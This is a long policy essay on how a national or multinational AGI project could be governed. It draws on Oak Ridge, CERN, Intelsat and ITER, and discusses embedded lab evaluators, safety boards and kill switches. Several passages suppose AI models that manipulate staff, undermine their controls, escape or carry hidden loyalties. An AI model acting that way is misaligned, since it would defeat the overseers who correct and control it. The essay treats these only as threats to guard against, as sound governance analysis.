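During the war, a factory complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form used in bombs, from the rest of the uranium. Most of the workers didn't know what it was for. By Feynman's account, they kept getting their measurements of the uranium wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to go and see why. The army objected because its policy was to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos. When Segrè did get in, he saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way when it contained purified uranium-235, and when they saw no reason not to, he asked if it wouldn't explode.

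The army had thought about the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and they knew the factory would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium far more easily. Feynman recalled that in water, less than a hundredth as much uranium could start a chain reaction. The reaction would have been far weaker than a bomb, but its radiation could have killed the people nearby.

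Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept in one place, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but missed more on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through walls, so two stores that were safe separately could be dangerous together. The remedies were simply to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to keep the boxes further apart.

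The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers designed the next plant so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. Feynman pointed at a symbol he didn't recognise on the blueprints and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault.

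Feynman told this story about thirty years later, and he was a practised storyteller, so the dialogue may not be exact. The mistake could happen without anyone being greedy or lazy, because the factory was run by people who didn't understand the danger and hadn't been seen by those who did. An AGI project could make the same mistake if the engineers who connected a model to a network weren't allowed to read the testing team's findings about it.

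Explaining the physics did not make Oak Ridge completely safe. In 1958, uranium solution drained into a drum by mistake at one of its plants, setting off a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to high doses of radiation.

Secrecy also slowed the bomb project. The young soldiers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without being told what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain, they solved nine in three months. The explanation wasn't the only cause, because Feynman had also taken over the group by then and its members had learned to run several problems at once. Still, a director who wants secrecy to gain time should account for the delays it causes.

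### What outsiders can see at the labs

Private labs have secrets too, but in 2026 outsiders can see much of what they do. The leading American labs usually publish a system card with each major model, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Outside organisations have also found serious faults, such as the one METR and Redwood discovered in OpenAI's monitoring.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September have begun to arrive. Six METR employees now have offices and computers at Anthropic, with about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can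 publicly object to a removal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for models that try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

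In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, which could easily discourage someone with a serious complaint. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

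The labs also choose their evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

Even so, outsiders can put some pressure on the labs. In the week of the METR announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to CNA, METR proposed its own terms that Wednesday, and Anthropic announced the next day that it would have no veto. Anthropic had reportedly begun to soften its position before then, so publicity may not have caused the change. But the press could follow the negotiation only because neither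 side was secret.

A state can also take a lab to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no evaluator has seen.

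### What classification would leave

Most of these checks would be weaker in a classified project, though a few might be stronger.

| Source of scrutiny | Private labs in late 2026 | A classified national project |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Labs publish much of them in system cards | Only people with clearances could read them |
| Outside evaluators | They publish findings, with some details removed | They would need clearances, and officials' permission to publish |
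| Unhappy staff | They can resign and speak, though it may cost them money or a career | They could go to an inspector general or Congress, but could face prison for telling the press |
| Journalists | They can interview staff, customers and victims of incidents | They would depend mostly on leaks |
| Courts | States and customers can sue | The government could ask a judge to dismiss a case to protect state secrets |

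Congress can oversee secret programmes, but it has sometimes known very little about them. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste began asking about an enormous factory in Washington state. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked Truman to drop the inquiry, and he did. Truman did not get a full account of the atomic bomb until he became president in April 1945.

Congress has since set up intelligence committees and passed laws that require reports on secret work. But for the Pentagon's most closely held programmes, the defence secretary may inform only the senior members of a few committees. A handful of politicians without expert staff could find out that an AGI project existed and how much it cost, but would struggle to judge whether its safety tests were any good.

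Inspectors with security clearances can do more than people without them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, sends experts into nuclear weapons plants and publishes many of their findings. But its access depends on political support. In 2018, the Department of Energy issued an order that limited what the board could see. Congress strengthened the board's legal rights the next year.

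Inspectors with security clearances might see more than METR does now. Anthropic doesn't show METR the design of its models, partly because competitors would like to know it. A government project would have no commercial reason to hide the design from government inspectors, who could also read secret intelligence about foreign rivals. However, the inspectors couldn't tell the public much about what they learned.

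Hadshar and Davidson add that a single project would leave fewer independent people with both the technical skill and the motive to expose misconduct. They worry especially about secret loyalties, where someone builds an AI system that covertly serves a particular person or group. If there were several competing labs, experts outside the lab responsible might discover this, whereas in a single project most of the experts would work for the organisation they needed to expose.

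### Checks inside the project

Supporters of a public project can reply that it could build its own checks, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven. Under her plan, technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a warning list. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel outside their chain of command, through a representative who would keep their name secret.

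These reports would take staff time, and would delay the project somewhat if training had to wait for the tests. Project leaders could weaken them by shortening the warning list or punishing people who complained. The US office that handles federal whistleblowing describes the legal protection for such channels as "untested". The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but an engineer with a reasonable yet vague fear about a model might not qualify. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

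Any technical employee could also stop a training run by contacting a duty officer. The project would keep this officer away from the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause within an hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Toyota lets its factory workers stop production in a similar way. If 500 employees each stopped training for an hour once a year, the project would lose about three weeks. The president could also order a halt, but if a dispute over a halt reached the board, only the board could restart training. A spy on the staff could use employee pauses for sabotage, and a director who disliked pauses might still pressure the duty officer.

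Hastings-Woodhouse's plan centres on the board, which would vote before training began, between the main stages of training, before staff used a model for research, and before the model got access to new systems. Each time, the builders would have to present a safety case and win more than a simple majority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks reactor designers to show that large core meltdowns should happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for very advanced AI, so the board might have to refuse approval for a long time. Members would also be hard to find. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A president who couldn't overrule the board might fill it with allies, and Congress could repeal its powers.

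An audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and that the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage, so that the people deciding how much risk to accept would not also measure it. Both teams would need people with rare skills who could otherwise do alignment research. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving the audit to a special inspector general. But presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. The defence secretary can also block an investigation by the department's inspector general to protect national security, although Congress must then receive an explanation.

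A geopolitics division would track foreign projects and plan for crises, including stolen weights, threats of war and an attempted coup by people inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The division would cost little, but the project would have to give up some secrecy under one of its plans. If a dangerous discovery stopped American training, officials would tell China about it and ideally share evidence. The president could ignore the division's estimates or let its analysts know which ones would be welcome.

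If countries agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but a banned computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre. A verification team would therefore develop chips that need a licence to run, or that can't join large clusters. This would take money and chip engineers, probably for several years, but it wouldn't delay the AGI project, because the team could work outside the project's secret core. Rivals could help, as in 1988, when the US and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions. But a government could develop the chips and never negotiate a treaty, which would make the work useless.

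The safety measure that would set the project back most may be a cap on how much AI systems can speed up its own research. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to supervise it. A project with 100 reviewers would then need 3,000. If the project capped the speed-up at three times while an uncapped rival reached ten, the rival would gain seven months of ordinary progress every month. A six-month lead would disappear in less than four weeks. The board would approve the cap, but the project's managers would probably measure the speed-up, and they could appear to stay under the cap by choosing a low estimate.

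Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that these rules would delay AGI until researchers made scientific breakthroughs, and nobody knows how long that would take. A project that followed them strictly might have to wait for years. Audits, foreign intelligence and work on verification mostly require money and staff, which a rich government can spare. The board, the pause rules and the research cap are the measures most likely to delay the project. A government could quietly weaken those three measures and still appear to have a full set of safeguards.

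### A four-month delay, decided three ways

An imaginary national project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its safety team finds that people can no longer supervise the next model properly. Developing adequate oversight would take four months, during which the project would have to stop training more capable models. The oversight would then use 30% of the project's computing power.

If the rival kept up its pace, the pause would cut the lead to two months. If progress were proportional to computing power, the project would then do only 0.7 months' work each month, and the rival would catch up in a little under seven months. The project would finish first only if AGI was less than about 4.7 months of full-speed work away when the safety team reported. Progress probably depends less on computing power than this, so the lead might last longer. The government could also restore full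 speed by buying 43% more chips, if it could get them, but that wouldn't recover the four months lost to the pause.

Without a board, the safety team would report to the director, who would decide what to tell the president. If the director and the president were both cautious, training could stop that afternoon, before any board could meet. But a director with orders to win could easily compromise by giving oversight 10% of the computing power and one month. The project's lead would stay close to five months. The director could truthfully say the project had slowed down for safety, and nobody outside would know that the safety team had asked for much more.

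An advisory board would at least see the safety team's report. If it backed the full request, the president might have to respond, as the energy secretary must respond to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but could still refuse. Ignoring a board of experts can be embarrassing when the public knows about it, but in a classified project only a few officials and members of Congress would know. The board would probably get most of the computing power it backed, because money can replace that, but only some of the time. If the method needed the full four months of research, the project might use 30% of its computing power for oversight that didn't work.

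A board with binding powers could refuse to approve the next training run. If the board had five members and approval needed a two-thirds majority, two doubtful members could stop the project. The president could wait, ask Congress to change the law, or have the builders come back with a better safety case. Ordinarily, the project would probably lose the four months.

The delay would not always make the world safer. Suppose the project's model would have a 12% chance of causing a disaster without the new oversight and a 3% chance with it, while the rival's model would have a 21% chance. Waiting would then reduce the total risk only if the rival had less than a 50% chance of finishing first. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategy to others as far as possible, so the board might refuse even when the rival was very close and very reckless. The president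 would then have a serious argument for overruling it.

### Whether the rule would hold in an emergency

A binding board would face its hardest test if intelligence officials told the president that a hostile state was weeks from AGI. American courts have sometimes enforced the law against a president during a war. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and he returned the mills. But a training run that went ahead for eight weeks would have used up half of the four-month delay. The steel companies were also able to sue at once because the seizure was public.

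Secrecy makes a binding rule easier to break. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency collect some Americans' communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required. His lawyers argued that his wartime powers allowed it. In March 2004, the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify the programme as lawful, but Bush renewed it. He agreed to change it after several senior officials, including the head of the FBI, prepared to resign. The public did not learn about the programme until December 2005. The officials' willingness to resign had more effect than the law alone, and an AGI project would need officials who were also willing to resign.

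A president could also dismiss the board's members. In May 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep members of two independent labour boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. The next month he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the existing body closest to the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Even if Congress made an AGI board's decisions binding, it might not be able to stop a president from dismissing the members.

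The law could be worded so that a president gains less by dismissing the board. Trump's dismissal left one of the labour boards with too few members to decide cases. If the law banned any large training run without the board's approval, a president who dismissed the board would have nobody to approve the run, and would normally need the Senate to confirm new members. If the law allowed training unless the board objected, dismissing the board would let the project continue. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety rules require approval, which is much safer.

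The board might also control training through the chips themselves. The licensed chips she proposes for treaties could in principle stop working unless the board renewed their licence. Nobody has built such a system for an AGI project, and a president might resist it for the same reason commanders resisted locks on nuclear weapons.

Hadshar and Davidson point out that competing labs check one another because they want to survive, while a single project's internal checks are only policy and so easier to abandon. A board whose decisions were binding probably wouldn't stop a president convinced the country was about to lose. It would help more in the many less dramatic cases, when the evidence about a rival was vague and the president would rather accept a four-month delay than dismiss the board or break the law. A president would also find it much harder to remove a veto held by another government.

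## Multinational projects on the model of CERN or Intelsat

If several governments owned an AGI project and each could block its next training run, its safety rules might survive a crisis in which an American president would overrule a purely American safety board. The president could dismiss the board's members but not a partner government such as Japan's. Some former rivals would also become partners. But a joint project can have these advantages only if it builds AGI itself, and many of the projects people call a "CERN for AI" would not build it.

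### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

European governments founded CERN near Geneva in 1954 to build physics machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Chatham House, a British think tank, says the idea of a similar coalition for AI research is becoming more prominent.

People now use the name "CERN for AI" for very different plans. The Simon Institute, a Geneva group that works on international governance, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name, and found four main meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. This summary comes from a comment under the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The essay's author drafted the comment with Claude, so some details may be wrong.

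*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two separate institutions. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would give more countries access to advanced AI, while an "AI Safety Project" would bring leading researchers together to work on safety. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants something like the second, because he thinks more capable systems alone won't solve some safety problems (*A CERN for AI and the global governance*). A shared safety laboratory could do useful research that companies neglect, but it couldn't make OpenAI or a Chinese lab wait for the results.

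The European versions are mostly plans for a new competitor. In *CERN for AI*, a report from the International Center for Future Generations (CFG), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose spending €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory with trustworthy AI as its core mission. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes making it an EU "joint undertaking" with different levels of membership. By contrast, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen described a plan for four "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, as "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*.

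A well-funded European laboratory might take more care than American companies do. But it would also add a developer to the race, and in the race model extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. In a course project, *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, Wright found it unclear whether some proposals were meant to promote safety or capabilities, so a government that joined such a project to improve safety could end up funding a faster race.

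### How partners might pay more for safety

A joint project that builds AGI could lengthen its lead by including its nearest rival. If the United States and China worked together, the next developer might be years behind, and the partners could spend much of that time on safety. Enmity might also fall, because each government would share in the other's success.

A project that included only American allies would remove far fewer rivals. Britain and the Netherlands have no government AGI project close behind the American labs, so recruiting them would leave the Chinese labs as close as before. But the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a coalition that controlled those machines could slow its rivals.

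The members could also ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that this monopoly would be valuable even if it only let the developer pause for a few months at a time. The best time to pause may be after AI systems can do research, because they could then do far more safety work each month. Such systems might not be perfectly aligned, but Forethought thinks people could control them, or even pay them, if they were only about as capable as human researchers.

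Finally, members could veto risks that other members want to take. A government that gets little of the profit but would bear the full harm of a disaster has a strong reason to do so. But it could also use the veto to bargain for something unrelated, such as more data centres on its territory, and drop its safety objection once it got them.

### MAGIC, the only lawful builder

The strictest design would give one institution a worldwide monopoly. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only the consortium be allowed to train models above a set amount of computing. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs from anyone else. They would also track advanced chips and stop selling them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

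MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that people could understand them and limit what they could do. It would build more capable models only after proving these safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough, which is a clearer commitment to accepting delay than any other major design makes.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that safer designs carry a "safety tax" in lost usefulness, because connecting an AI system to the internet or giving it more computing power makes it both more useful and more dangerous. MAGIC could accept that loss because it would have no competitors.

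The plan has become harder to carry out since 2023. Companies now sell much more capable models than GPT-4, so a consortium that started at that level would be years behind them and would depend on the moratorium from the start. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs they want, so MAGIC could spend a very long time waiting. In the meantime, they would offer members benefits such as specialised AI systems for medical research. That might keep some governments patient, but probably not one that believed general AI would transform its economy or its army.

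Strict secrecy would create other problems. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for leaking secrets, as in a classified national project. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a central institution may be less inventive than many independent groups. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten labs, though this would be harder to guard.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI, proposes merging frontier AI efforts into one secure, safe and transparent project. His plan puts more emphasis on openness than MAGIC does. The project could publish its safety decisions while guarding its model weights, but some test results would help an attacker, so officials would still have excuses for withholding bad news. Brundage gives the plan a low "policy readiness level", meaning that it needs much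 more work before governments could adopt it.

The United States proposed an earlier world monopoly in June 1946, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. The Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto over punishment for violations. The plan lapsed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AGI consortium would face a similar dispute over whether the leading country should hand over its models before the others had proved that they had stopped developing their own.

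### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan concedes more to American power. It is modeled on Intelsat, which began in 1964 as a joint venture to run communications satellites. Comsat, the American member, held 61% of the votes at first. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share at 40%.

The founding members of an "Intelsat for AGI" would be the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their importance to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, with half of its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries.

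Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations only if the project approved the training run and could check that the model wouldn't become meaningfully able to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Four of the nine founders could therefore block a release.

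The second condition matters because companies could buy shares but not vote with them, so counting only voting shares would increase the American majority.

| Shares that carry votes | American share of the vote | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | No |
| All except the 23% for later buyers, if companies bought the lot | 68% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 78% | Yes |

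Forethought intends the United States to have 52% of the votes, so the project would probably have to adjust the count. But the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal includes neither an adjustment nor the rule about two-thirds of the founders. If negotiators adopted the draft as it stands, the allies could lose their power to stop a release.

The list of major decisions also omits the start of a training run. In the previous section's example of a four-month delay, the United States could order the next run by itself unless the project's safety rules already forbade it. Those rules would need a two-thirds vote. The allies would therefore have the most influence over safety at the beginning, while negotiating the rules, and before contributing any chips they should insist on precise conditions for a pause.

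The smaller founders would have one stronger power, because the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Japan, for example, could stop the computers without winning a vote, and it might be more willing to do so than the United States. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% of the profit equally, the United States would get about 28 times Japan's share, with less than three times its population. The average American would therefore stand to gain about ten times as much from going ahead as the average Japanese person, while both would face the same danger.

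Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. A milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and have the power to destroy them, so that one country could slow the project but not stop it. A loose precedent is the American Thor nuclear missiles that Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963, which could be fired only if a British and an American officer both turned their keys. But the United States gained a base from that arrangement, while here it would be giving other countries power over its own industry.

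Forethought expects countries to bargain very differently if they think AGI is close. Allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own project. The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips in return for giving up some control. If its leaders thought AI was only about as important as the internet, these gains might not persuade them to share control.

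The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. Governments would have to settle permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might control the most powerful technology in history, so it would have much less reason to compromise than it had over satellites.

The proposal's author only tentatively favours it and has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because he or she now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead to alignment being solved. If so, private labs will pay for most of the necessary safety work, and a joint project would have much less to add. The author also worries about slow bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual such an institution would be.

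### A company with shareholders everywhere

Some benefits of partnership might not require a public project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI and that investors worldwide be able to buy their shares. The companies would operate under the laws of their host country. Foreign governments and citizens would get part of the profit, so they would have less to lose if an American company developed AGI first.

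Under this arrangement, both the company's managers and the host government could veto a dangerous training run, whereas in a national project only the government could. But both might let the run proceed if the managers wanted the revenue and the government wanted to beat China. Commercial pressure would also remain, even if a million small shareholders in India or Brazil made the company's success more widely popular.

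One advantage of Bostrom's model is that it is close to what already exists. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 gave outside investors a stake in a frontier lab, although the founders' special share leaves those investors with little control. Governments could encourage wider ownership within months, while a treaty organisation would probably take years to negotiate. Under Bostrom's model, the safety benefit would depend on the host country's regulation, as it does for any other private lab.

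### How CERN judged its own collider

CERN once had to answer fears like the one before the Trinity test. Some people thought its Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide at nearly the speed of light, might create a tiny black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might turn everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

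CERN asked six physicists, most of them from outside the laboratory, to study the risk, and they reported in 2003 that they found no danger. A second group updated the work in June 2008. Four of its five members worked in CERN's own theory department. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a panel of outside scientists, then had five of its members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examine the second report. They agreed with its conclusions.

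The main argument relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly hit the atmosphere, some with more energy than the collider can produce. The second group calculated that, over the Earth's history, cosmic rays had already caused as many of these high-energy collisions as about 100,000 complete programmes of experiments at the collider, and the Earth had survived them.

This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Steven Giddings, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, and they are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, they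 would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

The reviews took only some of the working time of fewer than 20 physicists, and neither delayed the collider. The second report appeared less than three months before the first beam, after CERN had spent billions of Swiss francs. Like the leaders of the Manhattan Project, CERN's managers would have had strong reasons to doubt a bad result.

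Critics objected that insiders had judged their own machine. The law professor Eric Johnson argued in 2009 that nearly everyone able to assess the physics had a career that depended on particle physics. Opponents also could not easily get a court to hear the case. A US judge dismissed a lawsuit without ruling on the science, and CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, France and Switzerland. An AGI project set up by treaty might have similar immunity, which would remove one of the outside checks that private labs now face.

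CERN published its reasoning, so physicists anywhere could look for a mistake. That makes its review more convincing than the secret wartime calculations, even if the reviewers had similar interests. CERN's reviewers also had extremely good evidence from nature, and a panel reviewing an AGI project would have nothing comparable.

CERN, a joint public project, accepted delay and lower performance even while it had a rival. After a magnet failure in September 2008 put its collider out of action for about 14 months, CERN ran it at half its intended energy for two years to protect the remaining magnets, although the American Tevatron was also searching for the Higgs boson. But this caution protected the machine that CERN needed to find the boson first. The choice would have been harder if the precautions had protected only people outside the laboratory.

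### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a small joint project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris with the support of the European Commission. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a way to advance "sovereign" European AI research.

The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The partners include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. They will provide money, computing time and engineering help, but have not published how much of the total will be cash.

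The seven governments are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. That would keep about 11,400 processors running continuously, roughly a ninth of the chips planned for a single gigafactory. If each processor did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a leading chip of 2023, a year's allowance would total about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, a seventh of the threshold in Forethought's treaty. Newer chips could do much more, but the laboratory plans to divide the time among several projects.

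The governments will pool their computing time in a public consortium. The consortium will own shares in a separate non-profit company, which will run the laboratory, hire researchers and choose projects. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders and its first lines of research. EFAI expects to begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

The laboratory's researchers will study models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the laboratory will practise open science and that its research will go beyond today's large language models. The laboratory is also meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with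 private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI is not an AGI monopoly. It does not plan to merge the leading labs, and its members have not agreed to ban frontier training elsewhere. It still has rivals, and Anthropic alone has made computing commitments hundreds of times larger than EFAI's announced budget.

Detailed press accounts of the launch mention no safety budget and no duty to do safety research. EFAI's founders have yet to set up the consortium and the company, and could still write such a duty into their statutes. CFG supported an earlier Franco-German plan, probably EFAI's forerunner, partly because it aimed at more reliable models. CFG also asked for "appropriate security measures" in its *Frontier AI Initiative*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but exempts models made solely for scientific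 research. EFAI might therefore have few legal safety duties until it released a model for wider use.

If EFAI reserved a tenth of its first billion euros for safety, it would have about €20 million a year, more than Britain's entire £15 million alignment fund. Its founders have talked mainly about things other than safety. At the close of the summit where EFAI began, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said of Europe's technology plans that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

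EFAI also differs from CERN in how it raises money. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a European association of AI laboratories attributes CERN's success partly to a treaty that guarantees stable public funding and keeps industry out of its decisions. EFAI will rely heavily on companies at first. A chipmaker may have little objection to safety research, which also needs chips, but it would gain nothing from a long pause in training.

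### Countries left outside

A joint project turns members into partners but can make outsiders more hostile. Even friendly countries may be excluded. When the EU adopted the CERN comparison, a Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the comparison was symbolic and did not imply a role for Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters.

Forethought would offer outsiders part of the profit and access to some models if they obeyed the training limit and did not attack members. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the profit, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the project's profit, which looks like a small reward for a great power that would have to stop trying to lead the most important industry in the world.

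China could invest as a later member and get more, but the United States and its allies would still control the project. A share in the most important decisions would probably persuade China more than money, but it would also make it much harder to win support for the plan in Washington.

### Slow decisions

International projects can be very slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has seven members, including China, Russia and the United States. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor in 2016. In 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034, partly because each member makes some of the components, so a mistake in one country can hold up all the others.

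ITER also shows that a joint project can accept an outside authority. Its founding agreement requires it to follow French nuclear safety law. In January 2022, France's nuclear regulator refused to let it continue assembling the reactor vessel, partly because of doubts about radiation shielding. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could dismiss the regulator. An AGI project could similarly place itself under a host country's safety authority, though the host would need to be a country that the other members trusted and the largest member couldn't easily pressure.

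An AGI project with no close rival could tolerate ITER's slow pace better than one with a rival three months behind. A multinational project's voting rules should also make stopping much easier than starting. If nine governments had to agree before switching off a model that was escaping, it might get out before they agreed. A single member could have the power to shut the model down at once, with a vote of all the members required to restart it.

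### Cheating and withdrawal

A member might promise not to train its own model and then do so secretly. States have broken similar promises before. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret programme to make such weapons after signing it.

Large training runs are easier to find than biological laboratories because they need so many chips and so much power, but this may change as algorithms improve. If, for example, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ in five years, and many more organisations could afford to train it. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the legal limit as algorithms improved. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban, and members would probably resist some of the reductions.

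The largest member could also cheat openly by withdrawing. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 after giving six months' notice. If it left an AGI project, the company doing the work and half the chips might still be in the United States. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights and splitting them among the founders, so that no single country could use a stored copy. But running the model requires reassembling the weights, and a government that seized the data centre at that moment might not need the other members' parts.

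### Who would control the controllers

A world monopoly on AGI would give one institution extraordinary power. Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies would be less dangerous than a single government, because each member would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards. The coalition's treaty would also let members ban models that are loyal to any one country or person. Researchers can't yet reliably check a model for hidden loyalties, so members would have to rely partly on trust.

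The safeguards would mainly protect the founders. Forethought acknowledges that most of the world's people would have too little say. An American government that turned authoritarian would still have 52% of the votes and half the computing power. If the coalition as a whole abused its position, there would be no independent lab to compete with it or expose it. Hadshar and Davidson's main concern about a single national project is the same.

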